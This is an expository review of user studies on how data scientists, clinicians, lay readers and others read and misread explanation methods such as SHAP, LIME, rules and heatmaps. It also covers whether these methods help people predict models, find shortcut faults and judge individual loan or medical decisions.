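An explanation can match a network closely and still give its reader a false belief, because people combine it with what they already know or assume. When a chart explaining a refused loan includes a bar for income, a data scientist thinks of other models she has built, a loan officer thinks of other applicants, and the refused applicant thinks of her own bank account. Each can therefore misread the chart in a different way.

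### Data scientists and faulty data

Data scientists would seem best placed to read attributions, because they know how models are trained and often have the data at hand. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by giving eleven of them a model trained on Adult Income data with planted faults. For one in ten people earning over $50,000, the researchers had replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The model therefore learned that 38-year-olds are unusually well paid.

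Five participants saw SHAP charts of a model made of many small decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and can be plotted directly. All eleven had a printed tutorial. On average, they noticed 2.5 of six planted or built-in problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Only four of the eleven questioned the peak at 38. One SHAP user ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result matched the chart for age, and concluded "All's good!" The chart correctly showed that the model had learned the peak, but the test result matched it because the test used the same faulty data. The participant mistook good evidence of what the model did for evidence that the model was sound.

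Only three noticed that education appeared twice in the data, under two names. A model can split its reliance on education between the two copies, so each bar understates education's total importance. A developer who deletes features that look unimportant in such a chart could delete both copies.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart for a single decision, and another 16.4% were partly right. More than half did not understand it at all, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true labels. The test was strict because respondents had to explain the axis in their own words, and someone can identify the most important feature without being able to do that. But a developer who mistakes a SHAP value of 0.25 for a predicted risk of 25% will make errors when she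 uses the number.

About half the respondents saw charts whose feature names had been rearranged so that the least influential features appeared the most influential. These people had less confidence in the model, so they were not ignoring the charts. However, they rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready for deployment. One of them wrote of a scrambled SHAP chart that a white, married, college-educated person with a high income "makes actual sense". About two thirds of all respondents considered the model ready to deploy.

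Respondents with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Respondents' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy (the correlation was 0.49). None of the models was a neural network, but a SHAP chart of a neural network has the same axes, and there is little reason to expect people to read it better.

Some of the eleven trusted SHAP because so many others use it. Its popularity is weak evidence that the software calculates correctly and no evidence that a particular user understands the result. Training may help users understand it, though a printed tutorial wasn't enough here. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes ten practitioners using a different explanation tool. Most answered their questions, but they struggled with background concepts such as prior class probabilities (how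 common each outcome is before anyone looks at the case).

### When two methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 almost always did this and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all knew that the raw numbers from LIME and SHAP are not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead.

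Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these habits. Suppose SHAP's top three features for the refused applicant are missed payments, income and debts, while another method lists missed payments, debts and years in the job. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only missed payments hold the same position in both, so the rank agreement is 1/3. The researchers applied such measures to six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. For a network that classified news texts, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels similarly (correlation 0.90), but the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

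Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. In a linear credit-risk model, an applicant with a below-average income can have a negative gradient for income but a positive marginal Shapley value. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of earning more, while the Shapley value compares her income with the average.

Much of what Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data fits this account. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and both measure slopes. Integrated Gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, and both measure slopes times distances. Methods from the first pair disagreed strongly with methods from the second. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the model's complexity because the true explanation becomes harder to find. That may be part of the reason, but it assumes that all six methods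 are meant to measure the same thing.

One interviewee described two explanations of a loan denial. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in the second, it counted against the denial. The interviewee said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. This reaction is understandable, but plausibility is a bad basis for choosing between explanations. If the network has learned something absurd about bankruptcies, the explanation that looks wrong may be the faithful one, and a developer who discards it loses evidence of the fault.

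In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners and researchers pairs of charts explaining the same prediction of reoffending and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This is partly because nobody had told them what the explanation was for, and the right choice between a slope and a difference from the average depends on the purpose. They could also have answered "it depends", which was arguably the best answer. At work, a developer with a precise question can rerun the model instead of choosing between explanations, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

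### Programmers who use language models

A programmer who asks a language model for code develops software, but usually did not develop the model. She can check the code independently by reading and running it, which few other recipients can do with what they receive.

Vitale and colleagues asked 37 people who use language models for programming to judge FeatureSHAP, which colours the parts of a prompt by their influence on the output. Nearly half were doctoral students, and 18.9% worked in industry. Each participant rated six examples, and the median ratings for faithfulness and usefulness were both 4 out of 5.

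For the faithfulness question, participants judged whether the most strongly coloured parts were also the most important to the model's output. They had no way of knowing what had driven the output, so they could only compare the colours with their own idea of what should matter, and therefore rated what this report calls plausibility. The survey also had no comparison group and did not ask anyone to find an error.

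The participants' comments are more informative than the ratings. One said they would reword a request after seeing that the model had put too little weight on part of it. Another worried about accepting code that handles the coloured requirements well but overlooks the rest. Vitale and colleagues point out that a requirement may have almost no colour either because the model left it out of the code or because the model would have met it without being asked. Developers can't tell which from the colours, but they can find out by running the code on a suitable test.

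### Doctors and what they expect to see

Domain experts have knowledge that the model's developers often lack, and they use it to judge whether an explanation makes sense. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular clinicians, ten participants said that SHAP charts matched their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to rank first, and it did. Another asked what a SHAP value was, but most found the charts intuitive after a brief explanation.

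If the chart is faithful to the model, a match with the clinician's experience is some evidence that the model is sound. A network that relies on NT-proBNP is less likely to have learned an irrelevant cue, such as which scanner the hospital used. But the clinician already knew that the marker matters, so she learns little from the chart about whether the prediction is right for this patient.

Some of the clinicians wanted the chart to show normal ranges, which suggests a likely misreading. Doctors compare a blood value with the range found in healthy people, but a SHAP chart usually compares it with the average in the data, and the average patient in a heart clinic is ill. Suppose the upper limit of normal is 125, the clinic's average is 2,000, and a patient has 900. In a linear model that links higher values to higher risk, her bar is negative because her value is below the clinic's average.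 A doctor could find this reassuring, although her value is about seven times the upper limit of normal.

Clinicians often rate explanations very favourably. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports worded by a language model increased their trust in a system that detects irregular heartbeats, and nine would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* reports a trust score of 100%, but four fifths of the specialists trusted the model only conditionally. They found SHAP hard to understand without further explanation. They found Grad-CAM heatmaps of brain scans easy to understand, but the heatmaps did not give them enough confidence for a diagnosis, and they preferred the two together. None of these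 ratings shows whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

A comparison published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 came closer to observing decisions. Clinicians received an AI recommendation alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical account of the reasons. They accepted the recommendation most with the clinical account and least with the result alone. Researchers commonly measure acceptance as the weight of advice:

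weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A surgeon who first orders two units of blood, is advised to order four and settles on three has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the patient needed four units and the change improved her decision, or needed two and the change made it worse. Greater acceptance of advice is therefore an improvement in judgement only if people accept good advice more and bad advice no more than before.

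The clinical account can be medically sound without describing what the network did. If a clinician would write the same account for any network that made the same recommendation, the account may help a colleague assess the recommendation on medical grounds, but it gives her no reason to believe anything about the network.

### Lay readers and numbers

Lay people have less to compare an explanation with. Ehsan and colleagues studied how this affects their reading in *The Who in XAI*, which first appeared in 2021. People with and without AI training watched robots perform a task and explain their actions. One robot gave reasons in ordinary sentences. Another displayed only its Q-values, numbers that estimate the reward from each possible action, with no explanation of what they meant.

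Both groups read too much into the numbers. The people with AI training associated them with logical thinking and expected to use them to diagnose the robot, even when they couldn't say what the numbers stood for. Those without training tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence, partly because they couldn't follow them. The Q-values showed only how the robot ranked its options, not why one option was better. A trained reader might discover this by trying to predict the robot's next error, but an untrained reader would probably need someone to explain it.

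The refused applicant could react the same way to a chart that gives her existing debts a value of 0.094. The three decimal places make the value look precisely measured, but another baseline would give a different number, and a second run of a sampling method might too.

People affected by a decision may also have professional knowledge. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* followed nurses whose rosters came from an AI system. After an hour of training, 82 of 156 regularly looked at the SHAP explanations, and those who looked more often were more satisfied (correlation 0.456). The paper notes that satisfied nurses may be more willing to look, and that the study did not test whether anyone read the charts correctly. Satisfaction is therefore not evidence of understanding, since a nurse who wrongly concludes that her seniority earned her a free weekend may be as satisfied as one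 who is right.

### Turning a chart into prose

One response to unreadable charts is to have a language model describe them. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that sends SHAP values and charts to an OpenAI GPT model, along with plain feature names, units and the purpose of the prediction. The developer can also choose the language of the explanation and specify whether the reader is an expert.

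They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated how well they felt they understood the model. The generic text was the chatbot's explanation of the chart when given no background. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

| Explanation | Five lay people | Two doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
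| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The lay readers gained much more than the doctors, who could already interpret the blood values and wanted short texts, but the lay readers' final average was only slightly above the middle of the scale. Their confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but Dwiyanti and colleagues did not test whether they had understood it. Without such a test, the rise in confidence is weak evidence of understanding, since prose did not make simulated readers any more accurate in the study by Lukassen and colleagues.

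Prose also introduces new errors. During development, the chatbot sometimes confused the average prediction with the patient's prediction, which are the two ends of a SHAP chart. Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to the instructions to prevent this. One of their sample texts still has a less obvious problem. It says that a patient's high level of the liver enzyme GGT pushed the prediction towards disease, and adds that the cause may be alcohol use. The diagnostic model had only blood tests and demographic data, and no information about drinking. The remark came from the language model's general medical knowledge, but a patient could easily think that the diagnostic system had identified her as a drinker.

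A bar chart at least makes it fairly clear which statements come from the SHAP values. A fluent paragraph mixes them with background knowledge and guesses, and the reader cannot tell them apart. The software could mark the difference, for example by printing sentences about the model separately from sentences about medicine.

### Tables, length and familiar features

Extracted rules look easier to read than attributions because they are in words, but their layout affects how well people can use them. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues asked inexperienced users to solve problems using predictive models presented as decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and most found them easiest to use. A decision table lists the combinations of conditions in a grid, so an applicant can find her own case and see the neighbouring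 ones. With a list of rules, she may have to check every rule to be sure that no other applies to her.

Lage and colleagues varied the length and complexity of rule sets in 2019 and found that people took longer as the rules grew. Kaur and colleagues summarise this as cognitive overload, though the effect was clearer on time than on accuracy. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than extra length did. If a bank defines "weak record" as two missed payments or one default and uses the term in its rules, the rules get shorter but the applicant has to remember the definition. This is a reason to be careful when measuring comprehensibility by counting nodes or rules, as Craven and Shavlik did for TREPAN.

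Curves may be easier to read than bars. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people given the generalised additive model answered questions about the charts more accurately than people given SHAP, and reported less mental effort. Both the models and the chart designs differed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the format. But a curve for income shows the score at every income, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know, while a SHAP bar gives one number for her present income.

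An explanation fails if the reader doesn't know what its features mean, however good its format. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and her "character" is too low. She can't tell what "character" means or how the bank measured it, even though the explanation is short and grammatical. The researchers use a questionnaire, the Feature Understandability Scale, on which people rate how well they understand each feature, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome.

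The same team tested the idea in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026). They used one data set about telephone customers who might leave their provider and another about medical signs of smoking. For each, they took the eight or nine most informative features, kept the five that people understood best, and trained a random forest model on those. They trained a second model on the five most informative features. A short program then turned each model's SHAP values into sentences.

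Sixty people saw pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. The estimated probability of choosing the one with familiar features was 64.5% for the telephone data and about 71.5% for the medical data. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and the ratings for the two kinds of explanation differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points on a scale from 10 to 50. Neither difference was significant. People may notice a small advantage only when they see the alternatives side by side, and an applicant never sees them that way. Both tests measured how well people thought they understood the explanations.

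The model with familiar features was almost as accurate as the other five-feature model. On the medical data, both had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while forests trained on all 24 features averaged 83%. This gap probably came from limiting the models to five features to keep the explanations short, not from preferring familiar features.

This method has the advantage of changing the model as well as the wording. If the bank kept its network and only replaced "character" with "income" in the letter, the letter would be easier to read but false. A drawback of familiar features is that people already have assumptions about them. The medical model used height, weight and gender to predict smoking, and readers who understand these features may still be wrong about why the model links them to smoking.

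### What the law requires the bank to tell her

In its 2025 judgment about the Austrian mobile phone contract (C-203/22), the Court of Justice treated the reader's understanding as part of the duty to explain. The person affected by the decision must receive the relevant information in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can challenge it. A detailed account of every step in the calculation does not meet this requirement. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

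The Court did not rule on extracted rules, Shapley values or heatmaps. None of them alone seems to give the applicant an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to her data. A short surrogate rule may name the wrong feature, and an exact set of rules is usually too long to read.

A marginal Shapley chart can help establish which personal data the network uses, but it does not describe the procedure. Most of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed could not say what the score axis meant, so the applicant is also unlikely to understand a chart without an explanation. A heatmap of her payslip would not show her what she has to contest.

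The bank could meet the Court's requirements more directly by writing that a network estimated her risk from twenty named facts, that the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.6, that she scored 0.794, and that the same application with no missed payments would have scored 0.494. The last figure comes from running the network again. To check that the letter is easy to understand, the bank could ask a few people who have never seen a credit model what they would change before reapplying, and then run the network with those changes.

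## Whether explanations help people predict a model and find its faults

The bank carries out a small version of a standard test when it asks readers of its letter what they would change, then runs the network with those changes. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. Both use a criterion called simulatability, by which an explanation is good if it helps people predict the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces this criterion to a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim.

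Unlike a questionnaire, the test has right answers, which are the network's outputs. But a loan officer can also do well because she knows lending. Suppose she judges 85% of a set of applicants correctly and the network judges 90% correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 76.5% of cases and both wrong in 1.5%, so she predicts the network's output 78% of the time without having seen the network or any explanation of it.

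*MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a Shapley-based method for images. In its "forward simulation" test, 43 people saw photographs masked according to an explanation and named the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with the new method and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. But anyone who recognises a dog's head can name the dog without knowing anything about the network. Participants chose the new method as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%, although they had been slightly more accurate with Grad-CAM.

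Researchers can limit the influence of prior knowledge by choosing cases so that the model is wrong half the time. Someone who always predicts the true answer then scores 50% on a two-class task. A more thorough solution is to invent a task that nobody knows anything about. Researchers can also hide the explanation while people make their predictions, because it may reveal the model's answer. If a chart were green for approvals and red for refusals, people could score perfectly without learning how the network decides.

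### Heatmaps with a known error

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented such a task to find out whether people learn more from more faithful explanations. They simulated the AI and its explanations because nobody knows exactly how faithful a heatmap of a real network is.

They generated wandering curves of 200 points, then added a peak to each curve in Class A and a valley to each curve in Class B. The added peak or valley was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the curve. The curves also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could hardly tell without help which one determined the class. The simulated AI always gave the correct class, and a heatmap marked the region it had supposedly used.

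Baer and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups, whose heatmaps overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. For the 55% group, they shifted the coloured region sideways by nearly half its width. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, and people had to work out that a peak there meant Class A. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

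| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower at 85% overlap than at 100%, but this difference was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%.

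People's accuracy hardly fell between the 70% and 55% conditions, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. However, people at 70% were already only 4.4 points above chance, so a 10-point fall would have put them well below it. Accuracy may have levelled off simply because it had little room to fall.

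The averages also combine people who learned the task with people who did not. In the 100% group, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, a score that someone guessing would reach about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near chance. If those 23 averaged 90%, the remaining 28 must have averaged about 52%. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 15 right. The less faithful heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

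It is unclear why so many people failed with fully correct heatmaps. Some may have misunderstood what the colours were for. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the curve. All four groups saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none.

### Predicting, explaining and feeling sure

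Of the 23 accurate predictors in the 100% group, only 12 could name the rule. Nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to link a shape with a class without being able to describe it, since peaks in an abstract curve are hard to put into words. But some may have found a way to predict correctly from the heatmap without knowing what the AI relied on. A high score in forward simulation is therefore good evidence that someone can predict the model on similar inputs, but weaker evidence that they could explain why it refused a particular applicant.

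Naming the rule did not guarantee accurate predictions either. Of the 17 people in the 85% group who named it, only eight got 16 or more curves right. Someone who knew the rule might still have applied it to the wrong part of the curve, because the heatmap pointed slightly to one side.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could predict the model or find its faults. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were close to chance. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the 100% group (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly had almost no correlation with it in the other groups. People's feeling that they understand is therefore least informative when the explanation is bad, and they usually have no way of knowing that it is.

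### Rules, weights and Shapley values

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about which kind of explanation best helps people predict a model. In the user study published with Anchors in 2018, students predicted models more precisely and with less effort from rules than from LIME's weights. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five methods on text and tabular data and found clear benefits in only a few cases, including LIME on tabular data. Differences in scoring probably explain part of the disagreement. Students in the Anchors study could answer "I don't know", which suits a rule that covers few cases, whereas Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input. They also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

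*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) suggests that the answer depends on the data. The researchers trained small neural networks to grade wines and to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six features for each task, and built two surrogates for each network, a decision tree and a linear model. The linear model's weights apply to all inputs, so they are not Shapley values. They chose cases on which each surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. The 340 participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture, and learned the network's output after each prediction. In some trials the explanation stayed on the screen, and in others people had to remember it.

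When people could see the explanation, they predicted the mushroom network's decisions correctly 78.7% of the time using the tree and 65.6% using the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the tree helped more partly because mushrooms follow less linear patterns than wines. For the wine network, people relying on memory were more accurate with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, but hiding the weights made no significant difference.

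Interviews with 24 students suggest a reason. They followed the tree from one threshold to the next while they could see it, but mixed up the thresholds when working from memory. With weights, many remembered only roughly which features counted for or against an output, which was often sufficient. An applicant might therefore do better with a rule while reading the bank's letter, but with weights when recalling it a month later.

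These scores probably overstate how well the public would do, because a comprehension test had excluded another 300 people. Everyone in the experiment also saw an explanation, so the results show which format worked better but not how much either helped compared with no explanation.

People found it much harder to change an output than to predict one. When they had to alter one feature of a wine so that the network would give it a different grade, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. Some of the students interviewed had repeated a change they had made before. The surrogates were also part of the problem. In a computer simulation of the participants' reasoning, changes that went well past a surrogate's threshold worked more often, which suggests that the network's threshold often differed from the surrogate's. Similarly, a refused applicant who raises her income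 to €2,501 because the bank's rule mentions €2,500 could be refused again.

There is less evidence about Shapley values. Lukassen and colleagues also altered the three most influential inputs to their electricity forecasts and asked the simulated readers whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. The readers were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values and 57.9% when they also had a written explanation, but the difference was not significant. Random guessing would have scored 33.3%, and always answering "higher" would have scored 46.7%, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 cases. The modest result is unsurprising, since Shapley values don't measure the effect of changing an input.

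### Learning a network's bias from heatmaps

Heatmaps have helped people predict the outputs of real networks, especially one with a simple bias. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six heatmap methods with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Most groups also saw heatmaps for the first five images, but nobody saw heatmaps while predicting.

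The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half the images, so recognising the animal did not help people predict its answer. By the third round, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps. A placebo group, who saw maps computed from the photograph without using the network, scored 61.4%. This was no better than seeing no maps, so the gain from Grad-CAM came from what its maps showed.

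The second network sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. SmoothGrad raised accuracy from 78.6% to 86.3% in the last round, and plain gradients and Integrated Gradients also helped. The third network sorted foxes into two kinds, and half of its outputs were again wrong. People without heatmaps scored 58.8% in the last round, and none of the six methods significantly improved on this.

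Colin and colleagues think the foxes were difficult because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters but not why. People can infer the model's rule when the heatmap marks snow or grass, but not when it marks the ears on both kinds of fox. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike.

Colin and colleagues also found that a deletion test did not predict which methods helped people. This seems to contradict Baer and colleagues, but they moved the same heatmap sideways and kept everything else constant, while Colin and colleagues compared six methods whose maps also differ in sharpness and complexity. The deletion test also has its own problems. Faithfulness can therefore matter to people even if a faithfulness score is a bad way to choose a method.

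### The case for heatmaps as fault-finders

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Researchers have used explanation methods to find several shortcuts that accuracy scores did not reveal.

The husky and wolf task comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photos of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, then showed its outputs to 27 students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

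In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted in an image classifier. The classifier, which used an older technique rather than a deep network, recognised horses partly by a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers used a program to sort many heatmaps into groups, and the heatmaps in one group highlighted the tag. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier identified a horse.

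DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 did well on chest X-rays from the same sources as their training data but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often marked the edges of the image, including the letters that technicians add to show the left or right side of the body. When the researchers swapped these letters between images, the networks' outputs changed.

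This is evidence that heatmaps can lead people to faults. Finding the horse tag and the X-ray letters was also useful, because ordinary tests on similar data had missed both. But researchers publish the faults they find, so we can't tell from their reports how many faults heatmaps failed to reveal, or how often a developer looked at heatmaps of a faulty network and noticed nothing.

### Faults that nobody pointed out

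Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in networks to test whether explanations would reveal them. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. In others, the added signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to images of other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it switched its prediction to the class linked with the signal for more than 85% of these images, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%, whichever signal they added.

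When the X-rays contained the tag, the faulty network's heatmaps usually marked it, but the sound network's often did too. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Depending on the method, the average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty network and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the sound one. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, marked the tag best for the faulty network but also gave the most false alarms. *Feature salience* (2026), which also used watermarks, argues more generally that explanations highlight whatever stands out in the input, whether or not it is informative for the task.

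The heatmaps were less effective at revealing the blurred background. On X-rays without a tag, they had no tag to mark, so a developer who inspected only those images would have had to notice that something was wrong with the rest of the heatmap. On such images, three of the four methods produced different heatmaps for the faulty and sound networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may therefore be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. But a developer with only the faulty network could not measure this difference, because they would have no sound network to compare it with.

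Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Some people saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and others saw the training images that had most influenced an output. A third set saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. The table shows median answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

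| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been told about shortcuts. The medians support a slightly weaker conclusion, because people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people without explanations did not. But their median rating for the faulty model was still 3, the middle of the scale, so they did not clearly reject a model that relied on a tag. Only people who saw TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts gave the faulty model a median below 3. Telling people about shortcuts did not change the medians for SmoothGrad, so knowing that there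 may be a fault is not always enough for people to reject a faulty model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) gave people linear models of apartment prices. Seeing the weights helped people predict the outputs of a model with only two features. But people who could see a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments than people who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartments themselves.

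In a newer experiment, accurate but irrelevant information seems to have had a similar effect. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting success for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

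Each of 83 participants saw eight candidates and the model's predictions. Some also saw accuracy figures, and others saw those figures plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of each candidate's grades. All of this information was correct. Of the 28 people who saw only the candidates and predictions, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in each of the other two groups. Nobody fully described the rule.

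The experiment shows that people can miss a very simple fault when an explanation omits the relevant feature's influence and gives them other things to think about. It did not include feature attributions, so it isn't evidence that a Shapley chart would hide discrimination. A marginal Shapley chart would probably have helped, since every feature except race and gender would have had a value of zero.

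### What makes a fault findable

The successful searches had several advantages that developers often lack. The first is that the fault was visible and confined to one place. Snow, tags and letters are easy to recognise when a heatmap highlights them, but other shortcuts are not. Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a network for detecting hip fractures relied partly on information such as the type of scanner. When they tested it on patients matched for this information, it did no better than chance. Traces of a scanner may be spread across the whole X-ray, so a heatmap could easily look normal.

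The searchers also looked at images that contained the shortcut. Someone looking at a horse picture without a copyright tag would have no hint that tags matter. Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by grouping heatmaps from many pictures, which made a pattern in a fifth of them stand out. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead adds up the heatmap colour over named parts of many images, such as "person", "rock" and "water". For a classifier of sports and other activities, this showed that the network relied heavily on the surroundings, and still did to some extent after training on less biased data. But the researchers already knew which surroundings went with which activity. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that if heatmaps are only grouped, someone still has to inspect the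 groups by hand and work out what to do about a shortcut.

Somebody also has to recognise that the marked feature is irrelevant. People can easily see that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, but most of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues did not question the planted peak at age 38. Some experiments make this step easier than it is in practice. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants had to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers from their heatmaps. The study used only images for which the more accurate classifiers had the more reasonable explanations. Developers can't count on more accurate networks having more reasonable-looking heatmaps.

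People find only some of a model's faults even when they are warned about them, know the subject and get feedback. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained a model of bicycle rentals on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions such as higher demand in strong winds. They told 42 people that the model was imperfect, showed them how each feature affected its predictions, and let them practise on 16 cases, half of which it predicted badly. The participants then had to choose which of six ranges of a feature contained a large error. They were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model did not lead to better results than a written guide.

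These people also had an easier task than readers of post-hoc explanations, because the model was interpretable and the curves showed exactly what it did. Everyone saw the curves, so the study can't show how many of the errors people would have found from the feedback alone.

The researchers who found the horse tag and the X-ray letters tested their suspicions by changing the images, which matters because heatmaps of sound networks can also mark irrelevant features. If the heatmap for the bank's payslip network marks a company logo, the developer can paste the logo onto a hundred genuine payslips that don't have it and count how many the network now flags. Like a Shapley chart, a heatmap is useful for deciding what to test. Even if none of the heatmaps she looks at marks anything odd, the network may still rely on the type of scanner.

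## Whether explanations help people judge individual decisions

A loan officer who can predict every output of the bank's network still has to decide which outputs to follow. Suppose the network refuses an applicant who would have repaid, and a faithful chart shows that missed payments raised the applicant's risk score the most. The chart helps the officer only if she can tell that the refusal is a mistake. She might, if she knows that a fault in the bank's system caused the missed payments. But if nothing she knows distinguishes this applicant from people who default, she will find the explanation sensible and refuse the loan too.

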